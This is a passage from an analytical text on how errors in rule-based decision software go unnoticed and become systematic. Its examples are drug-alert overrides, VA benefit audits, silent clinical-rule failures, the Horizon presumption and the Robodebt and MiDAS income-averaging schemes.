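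### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Disuse, the neglect of a useful system, is common in hospitals. The US agency's review of prescribing support cites an analysis of 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46 to 96 per cent of drug alerts. The overrides were appropriate in 29 to 100 per cent of cases, depending largely on the type of alert. In a separate analysis, 8 to 83 per cent of alerts were relevant to the patient, and the share was higher for programs that used laboratory results and other data about the patient.

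An alert can deserve attention even if it is usually wrong. If ignoring a true warning is 20 times as bad as heeding a false one, a warning is worth heeding when the chance that it is true exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Even the least relevant alerts pass this threshold. But this calculation leaves out the effect of false alerts on how clinicians respond to later ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians overlook true ones as well. This is called alert fatigue. The term is popular, but the US agency's review rated the direct evidence for the effect very low.

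*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that a high override rate does not establish alert fatigue. The clinician may know of an exception or have seen the same message before. Some alerts appear for the wrong reason. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a suicide-risk alert that used diagnoses from a patient's general problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for the current admission. A nurse may be right to dismiss such an alert for a patient who came in with a broken wrist.

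Recent figures show that clinicians respond to alerts differently depending on the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37 per cent of the alerts (882). They overrode 60 per cent when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only 4 per cent (37 of 949) otherwise. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the slowest breakdown (30 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the others). Clinicians who dismissed every alert out of habit would not produce this pattern. It is harder to say whether the overrides were right, because a patient who tolerated a short course in the past may still come to harm from a longer one.

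Clinicians sometimes override an alert because they doubt the data. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) studied an alert for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and the most common reason, in 283 cases, was that they would repeat the measurement. Overriding the alert is sensible when the reading is doubtful, provided that someone then repeats the measurement.

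### Overridden warnings in veterans' benefits

Override rates are hard to interpret unless someone checks the individual decisions. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) did this for staff who decide disability claims at the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA). Their software applies written rules, suggests ratings and dates, and warns of conflicts, but staff can override it if they enter a justification. *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (VA OIG, May 2026) estimates that staff made 50,800 overrides between April and September 2024. The auditors checked a sample of 244.

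| Subject of the warning | Estimated overrides | Sample | Estimated share not warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary re-examination | 660 | 137 | 73% |
| Same symptoms rated twice | 25,900 | 61 | 18% |
| Housebound benefit, rating or start date | 24,100 | 46 | 0% |

The headline figure of 9,900 faulty overrides, 19 per cent of the total, includes about 4,700 correct decisions with inadequate written justifications. The decision was wrong in about 5,200 cases, or 10 per cent of all overrides. In the other 90 per cent, following the software would have been a mistake.

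The sample contains only warnings that staff overrode, so these figures don't show that staff rely on the software to the right degree. If staff also accepted thousands of wrong suggestions, the table would not include those errors.

How often staff were right to override a warning depended heavily on its type. Regulations set out when the department may not order another examination, and the software can check most of those conditions, so staff seldom know anything that would justify an override. In one case, a regulation required a temporary rating of 100 per cent to drop to 10 per cent after six months. A member of staff ordered a re-examination and left the rating at 100 per cent, which led to an overpayment of about $16,000. Deciding whether two diagnoses rest on the same symptoms takes more judgement, and staff were right more often when they overrode warnings about this. They still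 made clear errors, as when one of them used the same foot pain to support two ratings.

The zero in the last row is less certain than it looks. It includes only ten housebound cases, and ten correct decisions in a row would not be surprising even if one in five such decisions were wrong overall. VBA's own analysis, which focused on overrides of suggested ratings, found only about 64 per cent of them accurate, while VA OIG considered all 24 in its sample warranted. If the true share were 64 per cent, only about one in 45,000 random samples of 24 would contain no errors. The two bodies must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases.

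VA OIG attributes the unwarranted overrides to missing guidance and feedback. In January 2018, local quality teams were assigned to review overrides, but VBA removed the procedure a year later, after finding that the lists were inefficient to work through and that most overrides were correct. Some staff told the auditors they believed their overrides were accurate because they had received no criticism. Nobody was keeping the count that Meehl asked for. VBA has agreed to bring back individual feedback and set itself a deadline of December 2026.

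### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

A doctor can dismiss most of a program's warnings and still assume a prescription is safe when no warning appears. Both habits can come from the same experience. Suppose 20 of her 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the program flags 15 of these along with 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 15 of the 113 flags (13 per cent) are correct, so she learns that most warnings are false alarms. Of the 887 unflagged prescriptions, 882 (more than 99 per cent) are safe, so she also learns to trust the absence of a warning. Both habits also save effort, since she can dismiss a warning with one click and doesn't have to do anything when none appears.

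The US agency's review lists both alert fatigue and overdependence on alerts among the unintended effects of these programs, but this does not establish that the same clinicians show both. The prescribing experiment comes closer to showing this, because its students sometimes ignored correct alerts and, as a group, also missed more dangers when the program failed to flag them.

If the doctor ignores every flag and has also stopped checking unflagged prescriptions, her patients can be worse off than if she had no program. The 15 dangers the program found reach them, and so do the five it missed, some of which she might once have caught herself.

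By the standard for reliance, her distrust of the flags is the worse mistake. She would find one danger for every seven or eight flags she checked, but only one for every 177 unflagged prescriptions. Accepting unflagged prescriptions without checking them is therefore often reasonable when time is short, but not when the program lacks data it needs, such as the child's weight in the dosing example.

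## Why errors go unnoticed

When a prescribing program shows no warning about a child's dose, the doctor can't tell whether the dose is safe, the child's weight is missing or the rule has stopped working. Errors of this kind can go unnoticed for years because nobody sees an output that looks wrong. Others go unnoticed because the organization's checks don't cover them, nobody finds out what happened after the decision, or the people affected never appeal.

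### Rules that stop firing

For more than two years, a reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston failed to appear for many of the patients who needed it. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced this fault and three others. The reminder was for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive, and it followed a simple rule:

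IF the patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year AND has had no thyroid test in the past year, THEN suggest a test.

The program recognised the drug by an internal code. In November 2009 the code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. Patients who started later had the new code, which the rule did not recognise. Since no reminder is due until a patient has taken the drug for a year, none were missing for the first 12 months. After that the number of reminders fell slowly, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it.

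Adam Wright discovered the fault by accident in February 2013, when he demonstrated the reminder on test patients and it did not appear. He and his colleagues estimated how many reminders were missing by fitting a trend to the periods when the rule worked, allowing for weekends, and projecting it over the faulty period. The trend predicted 33,293 reminders but the program had issued 23,519, so about 9,800, or 29 per cent, were missing. Probably fewer patients than that were affected, because the program can repeat a reminder for the same patient.

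The team then drew graphs of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. The reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to its rule, apparently by mistake, without specifying which sex or status. The program treated the unfinished conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. Over 850 days it failed to issue an estimated 177,000 reminders. The matching reminders for children aged one, three and four still worked, so doctors kept seeing lead reminders for other patients.

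Even after the team spotted the gap, the cause was hard to find. Staff were supposed to log every rule change by hand, but the log had no entry for this rule since 2006. The program also kept an automatic log, but that was faulty too, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to see how the rule had changed.

The other two faults produced too many alerts, and users reported both almost immediately. After a software upgrade, the program issued 1.24 million reminders, compared with about 381,000 predicted from the trend. It suggested a mammogram and a cholesterol test for a two-month-old boy. In the other case, a separate service that classified drugs broke down after a server restart and no longer placed any drug in the group that includes aspirin. The program then advised doctors to start such a drug for heart patients who were already taking one. That fault lasted 19 days, while each of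 the faults that suppressed reminders lasted more than two years.

A single user can hardly tell when an alert has stopped appearing. Suppose a doctor sees a certain reminder at random, once a month on average. Even if the rule works, she will go two months without one about 14 per cent of the time ($e^{-2} \approx .14$), so a two-month gap is weak evidence of a fault. A hospital with 200 such doctors would expect about 400 reminders in the same period. If there were none, the failure would be obvious to anyone counting them. A partial failure, like that of the thyroid reminder, is harder to spot even in the hospital's total, because a slow decline could also mean that doctors are prescribing less of the drug.

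Most hospitals still seem to depend on users to report malfunctions. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of these, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, and nine had found some through ongoing testing. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, so they may not be typical. Their answers probably also leave out many cases in which an alert failed to appear, since users are less likely to report those. Users who have stopped checking for themselves, as many students in the prescribing experiment did, are even less likely to notice a missing alert.

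Even when users notice an error, the people who need to know may not hear about it. At Brigham and Women's, users often knew about the malfunctions, but the software developers and the people responsible for patient safety were mostly unaware of them.

Later work suggests that these faults were not peculiar to the hospital, even though it had written its own record system. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar patterns across organizations and record systems, including faults after changes to codes and after upgrades. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, from a range of healthcare providers, involving the route by which a drug enters the body. These included both false and missing alerts.

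### Checks that follow the system's own rules

An organization that checks its own work will find only the errors its checks cover. VBA, whose staff override many warnings in disability claims, also uses software that grants some benefits with no staff involved. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 2026) examines payments to the survivors of veterans who died of a service-connected injury or illness.

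The software extracts data from scanned documents, such as the death certificate and the application, and applies written rules to that data. If a claim meets all the rules, the software writes the decision, authorises the payment and produces a letter to the survivor. It passes every other claim to staff, so it never refuses one itself.

It made about 8,100 grants of the relevant kind between September 2023 and August 2024. VA OIG drew two random samples of 80. One covered deaths that high blood pressure (hypertension) had caused or contributed to, which VA OIG sampled separately because early tests had suggested a higher risk of error in such claims. The other covered all other causes of death. VA OIG weighted the results to represent the whole year.

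| Fault | Found in 160 sampled grants | Estimate for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 | at least 7,969 |
| Decision lacked the full written explanation | 159 | at least 7,881 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | at least 7,020 |
| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | 134 | about 6,500 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | at least 189 |

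Nearly all the grants, at least 8,000, therefore had some legal or procedural deficiency. Most of these deficiencies did not change what anyone received, and the available evidence supported most of the grants, so the headline of WHQR's local radio report, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, is misleading. The missing information still matters. Federal law requires VBA to summarise the evidence it considered and to tell survivors which findings are in their favour, because such findings normally bind anyone who decides the claim later. The automated letters had a section for these findings, but it typically referred survivors to a general list of legal criteria.

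The finding on payment errors is more serious but less certain. Nine errors in 160 sampled grants give a best estimate of 418 errors for the year, or 5 per cent of grants, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 124 to 713. VA OIG reported a cautious lower limit of 189, and therefore stated that at least 2 per cent of the grants had payment errors. The amount of money involved is similarly uncertain, with a reported minimum of $2.7 million and a best estimate of $6.7 million. Both figures include underpayments as well as overpayments.

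One error arose from two conditions with similar names. A veteran's high blood pressure was officially connected to military service, but the death certificate gave the cause of death as pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Connecting the two would have required a medical opinion, but the software granted the claim without one. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, reports that the software approved payments totaling $22,692 within two days.

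VBA had known about the missing evidence lists for years. In April 2020, when the software was new, a VBA analyst reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The office in charge of survivors' benefits closed the report that month without taking action, reasoning that mentioning the application in the letter and the certificate in the decision would together satisfy the law. The fault remained in the grants from 2023 and 2024, and VA OIG found similar errors in 20 further decisions from September and October 2025.

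Regular quality reviews did not correct this either, because VBA used a weaker checklist for automated claims than for manual ones. For a manual claim, reviewers check whether the decision summarises all the evidence, whether staff gathered what they needed and whether the outcome is appropriate. For an automated claim, they mainly check whether the software extracted the data correctly, followed its requirements and reached the right outcome. A letter that leaves out the favourable findings can pass this review if nobody wrote a requirement to include them.

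VBA defended the difference by arguing that the manual checklist is meant to detect variation between members of staff, which does not exist in software that applies the same requirements to every claim. This justifies reviewing fewer automated decisions, but not checking them against fewer legal requirements. If about 88 per cent of letters leave out the favourable findings, a reviewer who compared three letters picked at random with the law would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of missing the fault. Payment errors take more work to find. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a reviewer would have to examine 45 grants for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

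VBA also maintained that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements. It pointed out that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not specify whether they belong in the decision or in the letter. This argument fails if the findings appear in neither, and VBA's own staff had agreed with VA OIG that the notice was inadequate. VBA has a stronger case on the full written explanation, which was a requirement of its manual. Staff said that people who processed claims by hand often used a short version too. In March 2025, the month VA OIG first presented its findings, the department removed the requirement for all survivors' claims, which ended one of the most common deficiencies without any change to the software.

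Another objection was that VA OIG had not explained how it determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error, or how the two samples compared. VA OIG replied that it had made no such finding and had sampled those claims separately only to test an early suspicion. It doesn't publish the number of payment errors in each sample, but the number can be worked out from the weights. Each hypertension claim in the sample stands for about 12 claims and each of the others for about 89, so the estimate of 418 works only if five of the nine errors were in the hypertension sample and four in the other. The difference between five and four errors in 80 claims is far too small to show that hypertension claims are riskier.

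Congress was also poorly placed to notice problems. A 2022 law called for a plan to modernise the department's systems, and listed the principle that automation should not be end-to-end. The department's plan did not mention that software was already granting these claims without human involvement. VBA's lawyers considered the principles aspirational rather than binding. Even if they are right, a legislator who read the plan would have had no reason to ask who was checking the grants.

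According to VA OIG's web page on the review, by 8 July 2026 VBA had met the recommendations on the checklist and on legal advice about the plan. The main recommendation, to make the decisions and letters comply with the law, was still open in August. VBA aimed to finish that work by the end of October 2026, after a switch to new software.

### Outcomes nobody follows up

Checking individual decisions can confirm that the system followed its rules, but an office can only judge whether the rules work if it knows what happened afterwards. Many offices find this out for only some cases, usually the ones the system flagged.

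Suppose a benefit office has 100,000 claims, 1,000 of them fraudulent. A rule flags 2,000 claims, and investigators find fraud in 500, or 25 per cent. Then a change of code, like the one at Brigham and Women's, prevents the rule from matching half of the claims it would have flagged. It now flags 1,000, and investigators find fraud in 250. The success rate is still 25 per cent, although the office now misses 750 frauds instead of 500. A manager could take the fall in flags as a sign that fraud is falling. HMRC was similarly reassured by the stable share of claimants with a travel match. The office would have to investigate some claims that the rule did not flag to discover the missed frauds.

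An organization may also count an error as a success. If the city records every refused heating supplement as money saved, a wrong refusal increases the savings by as much as a correct one. The reported savings therefore grow as the register becomes less accurate, at least until someone checks how many of the refused claimants really lived with another adult.

Harm can also be impossible to recognise from a single case. When a patient on amiodarone develops thyroid failure, it looks like a known side effect of the drug, and nothing in the file shows that a reminder to order a thyroid test never appeared. Wright and colleagues could estimate the number of missing reminders, but fewer tests will have been missed, because many doctors will have ordered the test without a reminder. The estimate also does not show how many patients were harmed.

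### People who do not appeal

Many organizations use appeals to judge whether their decisions are correct. Suppose an office makes 10,000 adverse decisions, such as refusals or demands for repayment, and 2,000 of them are wrong. If 5 per cent of the people wronged appeal and all of them win, the office overturns 100 decisions. That is 1 per cent of the adverse decisions, although 20 per cent are wrong.

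The share of appeals that succeed is no better an estimate of the error rate, because it also depends on how many of the other 8,000 people appeal. If 5 per cent of them appeal and all lose, 100 of 500 appeals succeed, or 20 per cent. If 1 per cent appeal and lose, 100 of 180 succeed, or 56 per cent. If 15 per cent do, 100 of 1,300 succeed, or 8 per cent. The true error rate is 20 per cent in all three cases. Only a review of a random sample of all decisions, including uncontested ones, can show how many are wrong.

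The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real rates will vary with what is at stake, how hard it is to appeal and what people know about the decision. For example, a woman who reads that the register shows a second adult at her address can see that it still lists her former lodger. If she reads only that she does not meet the conditions, she may assume that the office knows something she doesn't.

Even the letters approving survivors' benefits described evidence vaguely, for example as "The application", and omitted the date VBA received it. That date can affect when payments begin, and VA OIG found wrong start dates among the payment errors. A widow may never notice that she lost several months of payments to a wrong date, because she was still awarded benefits.

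People who are overpaid have even less reason to appeal, so an office learns almost nothing about wrong grants from appeals. The family that received $22,692 had no obvious reason to question it. These errors can still hurt recipients later. Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability lawyer whom WHQR interviewed, thinks the department may try to end benefits it granted by mistake but is unlikely to demand repayment.

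She also said that a refusal is not final if the notice lacks a legally required item, so the claim remains pending and the claimant can ask for a new decision. This right is valuable to survivors who know about it. VA OIG reviewed only grants, so its figures do not show how many refusals have the same defect. She and Nieberg also raise the possibility that the software rejects valid claims. But the software sends staff every claim it cannot grant, so a person would make any wrongful refusal, perhaps after a delay.

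### When a court presumes that the computer works

Someone who contests a computer's output may have to prove that the computer was wrong. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence on whether to change the law, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

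Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended repealing the section in 1997. The Law Gazette reports that prosecutions could fail merely because the evidence did not meet the technical requirements, and that the Post Office had wanted the change. After the repeal, the courts fell back on a presumption from judge-made common law that the computer had been operating properly.

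Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was faulty, but courts relied on its evidence to convict more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, used Horizon to record their transactions, and it calculated how much money each branch should have. When that figure was higher than the amount the branch held, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster of taking the difference.

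The Horizon scandal is relevant here because it involved trust in computer records, which rule-based systems treat as facts. A sensible rule such as "IF the branch is short of money, THEN open an investigation" could still lead to an investigation of an innocent person when the accounts are wrong. The scandal is not evidence about expert systems, however, because Horizon did not apply a specialist's rules or advise anyone what to do.

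It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the Post Office Scandal website, says there is no known case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. But a presumption can affect a trial without being mentioned, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove something that nobody disputes. The defendant then has to show that the computer failed. A subpostmaster could see the figures for one branch, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of faults elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that even when subpostmasters sued as a group, the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to prevent them from proving that Horizon was to blame.

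General reliability is also poor evidence about the cases that reach a court. Suppose an accounting system creates a false shortfall in 50 of 10,000 branches in a year, and subpostmasters steal from another 50. The accounts are right for 99.5 per cent of branches, so almost everyone who uses the system will vouch for it. But prosecutors look only at the 100 branches with a shortfall, and half of those shortfalls are false.

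There are practical reasons for some presumption that computers are reliable. Nearly every criminal case now involves computer records, and few defendants dispute the time on a phone bill. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the ministry's concern that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, accepts that the presumption speeds up litigation, but thinks it appeals to people partly because impressive machines seem reliable.

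Probable Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, proposed three levels of court scrutiny, one each for complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies and regulated, rule-based devices. This would spare courts a long inquiry into every breathalyser. But simple software is not necessarily reliable, since two unfinished conditions were enough to disable the lead reminder for more than two years. A court could judge reliability better from evidence of testing and a record of known faults than from the type of software.

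Parliament has discussed several ways to reverse the presumption. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE argued for such a requirement in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). In March Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a narrower version. A court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have met much of the concern about delay, because prosecutors would have had to prove reliability only where there was a real dispute.

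Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister saying that in France digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols. He said criminal justice in such countries had not come to a halt. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, told the House the need to remove the presumption was now clear.

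Baroness Chakrabarti nevertheless withdrew the amendment on 10 March. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. New rules could make it easier to challenge computer evidence, but he noted that the plan would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

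The March debate also covered Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, told the House that the program was faulty and depended on floppy disks that became corrupted. The government had agreed to pay compensation, and the first conviction was going to the Court of Appeal, though the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The woman convicted had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

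## How errors turn into systematic misuse

When an office keeps using a rule that produces the same wrong decision in every case of a certain kind, an error that would have harmed one person or family can harm hundreds of thousands. For four years, officials in Australia used averaged income to calculate welfare debts. In Michigan, a similar rule led to false findings of fraud.

### Random and systematic error

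Suppose 20 clerks decide 10,000 benefit claims a year between them, and each makes a slip in 2 per cent of cases. These 200 errors are random, because they have different causes and affect unrelated people. If each slip raises or lowers a payment by 100 euros with equal chance, the errors mostly cancel out in the office's accounts, leaving a typical difference of about

$$100 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 1{,}400$$

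euros. Now suppose a program makes no slips but has a rule that wrongly takes 100 euros from everyone with irregular work, and that there are 200 such claimants. The error rate is still 2 per cent, but these claimants lose 20,000 euros and the office keeps all of it. A person whom a clerk wronged this year has a 2 per cent chance of another wrong decision next year, while a person with irregular work gets one every year.

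Clerks' errors are also easier to notice, because clerks disagree. A clerk who misreads the law can affect only her own 500 claims, and a colleague who takes over one of her files will probably reach a different result, whereas running the program again gives the same result.

People also make systematic errors, for instance when they all learn from the same faulty manual. A systematic error is easier to repair once someone has found it. One correction fixes all future decisions, and a search can find the past decisions it affected, whereas finding the clerks' individual mistakes would require reviewing all 10,000 claims. The harm from a faulty rule therefore depends largely on how long the office uses it.

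### The argument in four premises

There is a general argument for expecting an office to keep using a faulty system:

1. The office acts on the output without checking it.
2. One defect affects a whole class of cases.
3. The people affected have to prove that the system is wrong.
4. The office gains from the errors or does not see them.

Wrongful use therefore becomes routine. Without a check, the errors reach people, and they reach many because the cases share the same defect. Most wrong decisions then stand, because many people can't contest them or don't try, and the office has little reason to look for the cause.

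Errors tend to turn into systematic misuse, but outsiders can still intervene. Much of this argument applied to Britain's matching of Child Benefit claims with travel data, but HMRC halted it within about three months, after public complaints. Australia's scheme continued for almost three years after similar publicity.

### Robodebt's averaging rule

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) used to recover welfare payments. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the scheme's rule worked.

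DHS compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had declared. If the two differed, it told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the program spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight. By law, however, the benefit depended on what the recipient had actually earned in each fortnight.

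Take a woman who earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no income. She correctly declares zero. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, so the program calculates

$$\frac{26{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000$$

dollars for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. Suppose the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150. At $1,000 she would be entitled to only $125, so the program finds an overpayment of $425 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in all. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises this to about $6,080, although she owes nothing.

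Both records in this example are accurate. If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the program would have placed all the income in the first half of the year and found no debt, but employers only had to state the financial year. The rule can also understate a real debt. Someone who secretly earned $2,000 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights, and nothing in the rest of the year, would have been entitled to no benefit and would owe $7,150, but the program would still calculate $5,525.

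Income averaging works when pay is steady. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commission accepted it as legitimate where other evidence showed that the average matched actual income, and officials had seldom used it before the scheme. But Professor Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost no recipients with income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many people also received benefits for only part of a year.

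### From manual reviews to automatic debts

For years, DHS had matched its files with tax data to choose cases for review. Officers examined the 20,000 or so files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, requiring the employer to provide details. The new plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many as the old process would have reviewed. DHS expected gross savings of $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per discrepancy. As the Royal Commission pointed out, a discrepancy need not mean an overpayment, and the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money.

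In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. That year, DHS's own analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated by hand. This figure includes small differences, but it gave DHS clear reason not to use the average as the only evidence.

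Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a brief in February 2015 that mentioned the need for new legislation. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government adopted the measure in its May budget, as part of a package it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

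In pilots that year, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. DHS never properly evaluated the pilots. In September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online process. By then, news media had reported many debts that were plainly wrong, and the Australian Council of Social Service had explained the fault to the minister in writing.

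In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, reported that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information", and ministers cited this as proof that the scheme was sound. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that income averaging was not permissible, but the department neither acted on the advice nor had it finalised.

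Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady pay. The government settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. In November the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged data.

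In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. It also settled a class action in November, on the day the trial was due to start. The refunds covered every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, so some of these people may have owed something, but DHS had not proved how much.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. One of the system's main rules averaged a claimant's quarterly wages over all 13 weeks of the quarter. Suppose a claimant earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks, then claims benefits for seven weeks without work. Her $7,800 in wages averages to $600 a week, so the rule treats her as having worked while she claimed benefits, and the agency finds that she committed fraud.

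Fraud is a more serious conclusion than overpayment. Even if she had earned $600 in one of those weeks, she might have made an honest mistake on the form, and an average can't show what she knew. MiDAS also had a major fault in importing data, according to records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. As a result, it often accused people without all the information it needed.

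The error rate in that title comes from a state review of some of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind the 93 per cent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, and its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave interim results in May.

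| Type of case | Reviewed | Not fraud on review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement (interim) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 48% |

The 93 per cent figure therefore applies to the fully automated findings. If the remaining staff cases were wrong at the same rate as those already reviewed, about two thirds of all findings in the two groups were wrong.

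The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging of quarterly wages, so the agency reversed these fraud findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often failed to do so, which means a reversal does not prove that the claimant was honest. Some claimants may have worked while on benefits, but the agency had labeled them fraudsters without adequate evidence.

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Claimants pursued a class action in federal court, and Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to broad reforms in 2017. The state later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

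### Staff who apply the same rule

The first premise, that the office acts on unchecked output, holds for Robodebt and for most of the Michigan cases in the 93 per cent figure. However, staff took part in more than half of the Michigan cases, and 48 per cent of those findings were also wrong. The difference between the two error rates does not measure what staff contributed, because the agency did not assign cases at random and staff may have received the ones with better evidence.

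In the staff cases, 72 per cent of the reversals (almost 5,000) came from averaging wages over a quarter. Staff who accept the average as proof will confirm a false finding however carefully they read the file. The 2015 manual version of Robodebt had the same weakness, because officers used the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond.

Robodebt also asked recipients to confirm the figures. Many correctly agreed that they had earned the stated amount in the year, but nobody warned them that DHS would spread it across fortnights, including those in which they had earned nothing. Their answers showed that the annual figures were accurate, but not that the figures were suitable for a rule that assessed fortnightly income.

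An error turns into systematic misuse when nobody checks the part that is wrong, or when those who notice the fault can't correct it. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, covers a warning from Australia's Centre for Public Integrity about a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it aren't allowed to adjust a wrong result.

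### Correcting cases without correcting the rule

Income averaging affected many cases in both places, but it was not the only defect. Robodebt's program sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to recognise that two names belonged to the same employer. In Michigan's staff cases, 28 per cent of reversals had causes other than averaging. In 15 per cent, for example, the agency had obtained new information from the claimant.

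A defect shared by many cases can be easier to stop, since one ruling can settle them all. The Amato settlement had this effect, and the Labor Department's decision on quarterly wages led to thousands of reversals in Michigan. But an office can also correct individual errors for years without changing the rule that causes them. Before the Amato settlement, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal had set aside a number of Robodebts because an average could not prove a debt. DHS followed the tribunal's directions in those cases, did not appeal, and continued to use averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn that the same argument had succeeded.

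### Who has to prove the error

The case for putting the burden of proof on recipients is that they know best what they earned and had a duty to report it. DHS defended averaging as a last resort for people who gave no information. Asking someone about last month's pay is reasonable.

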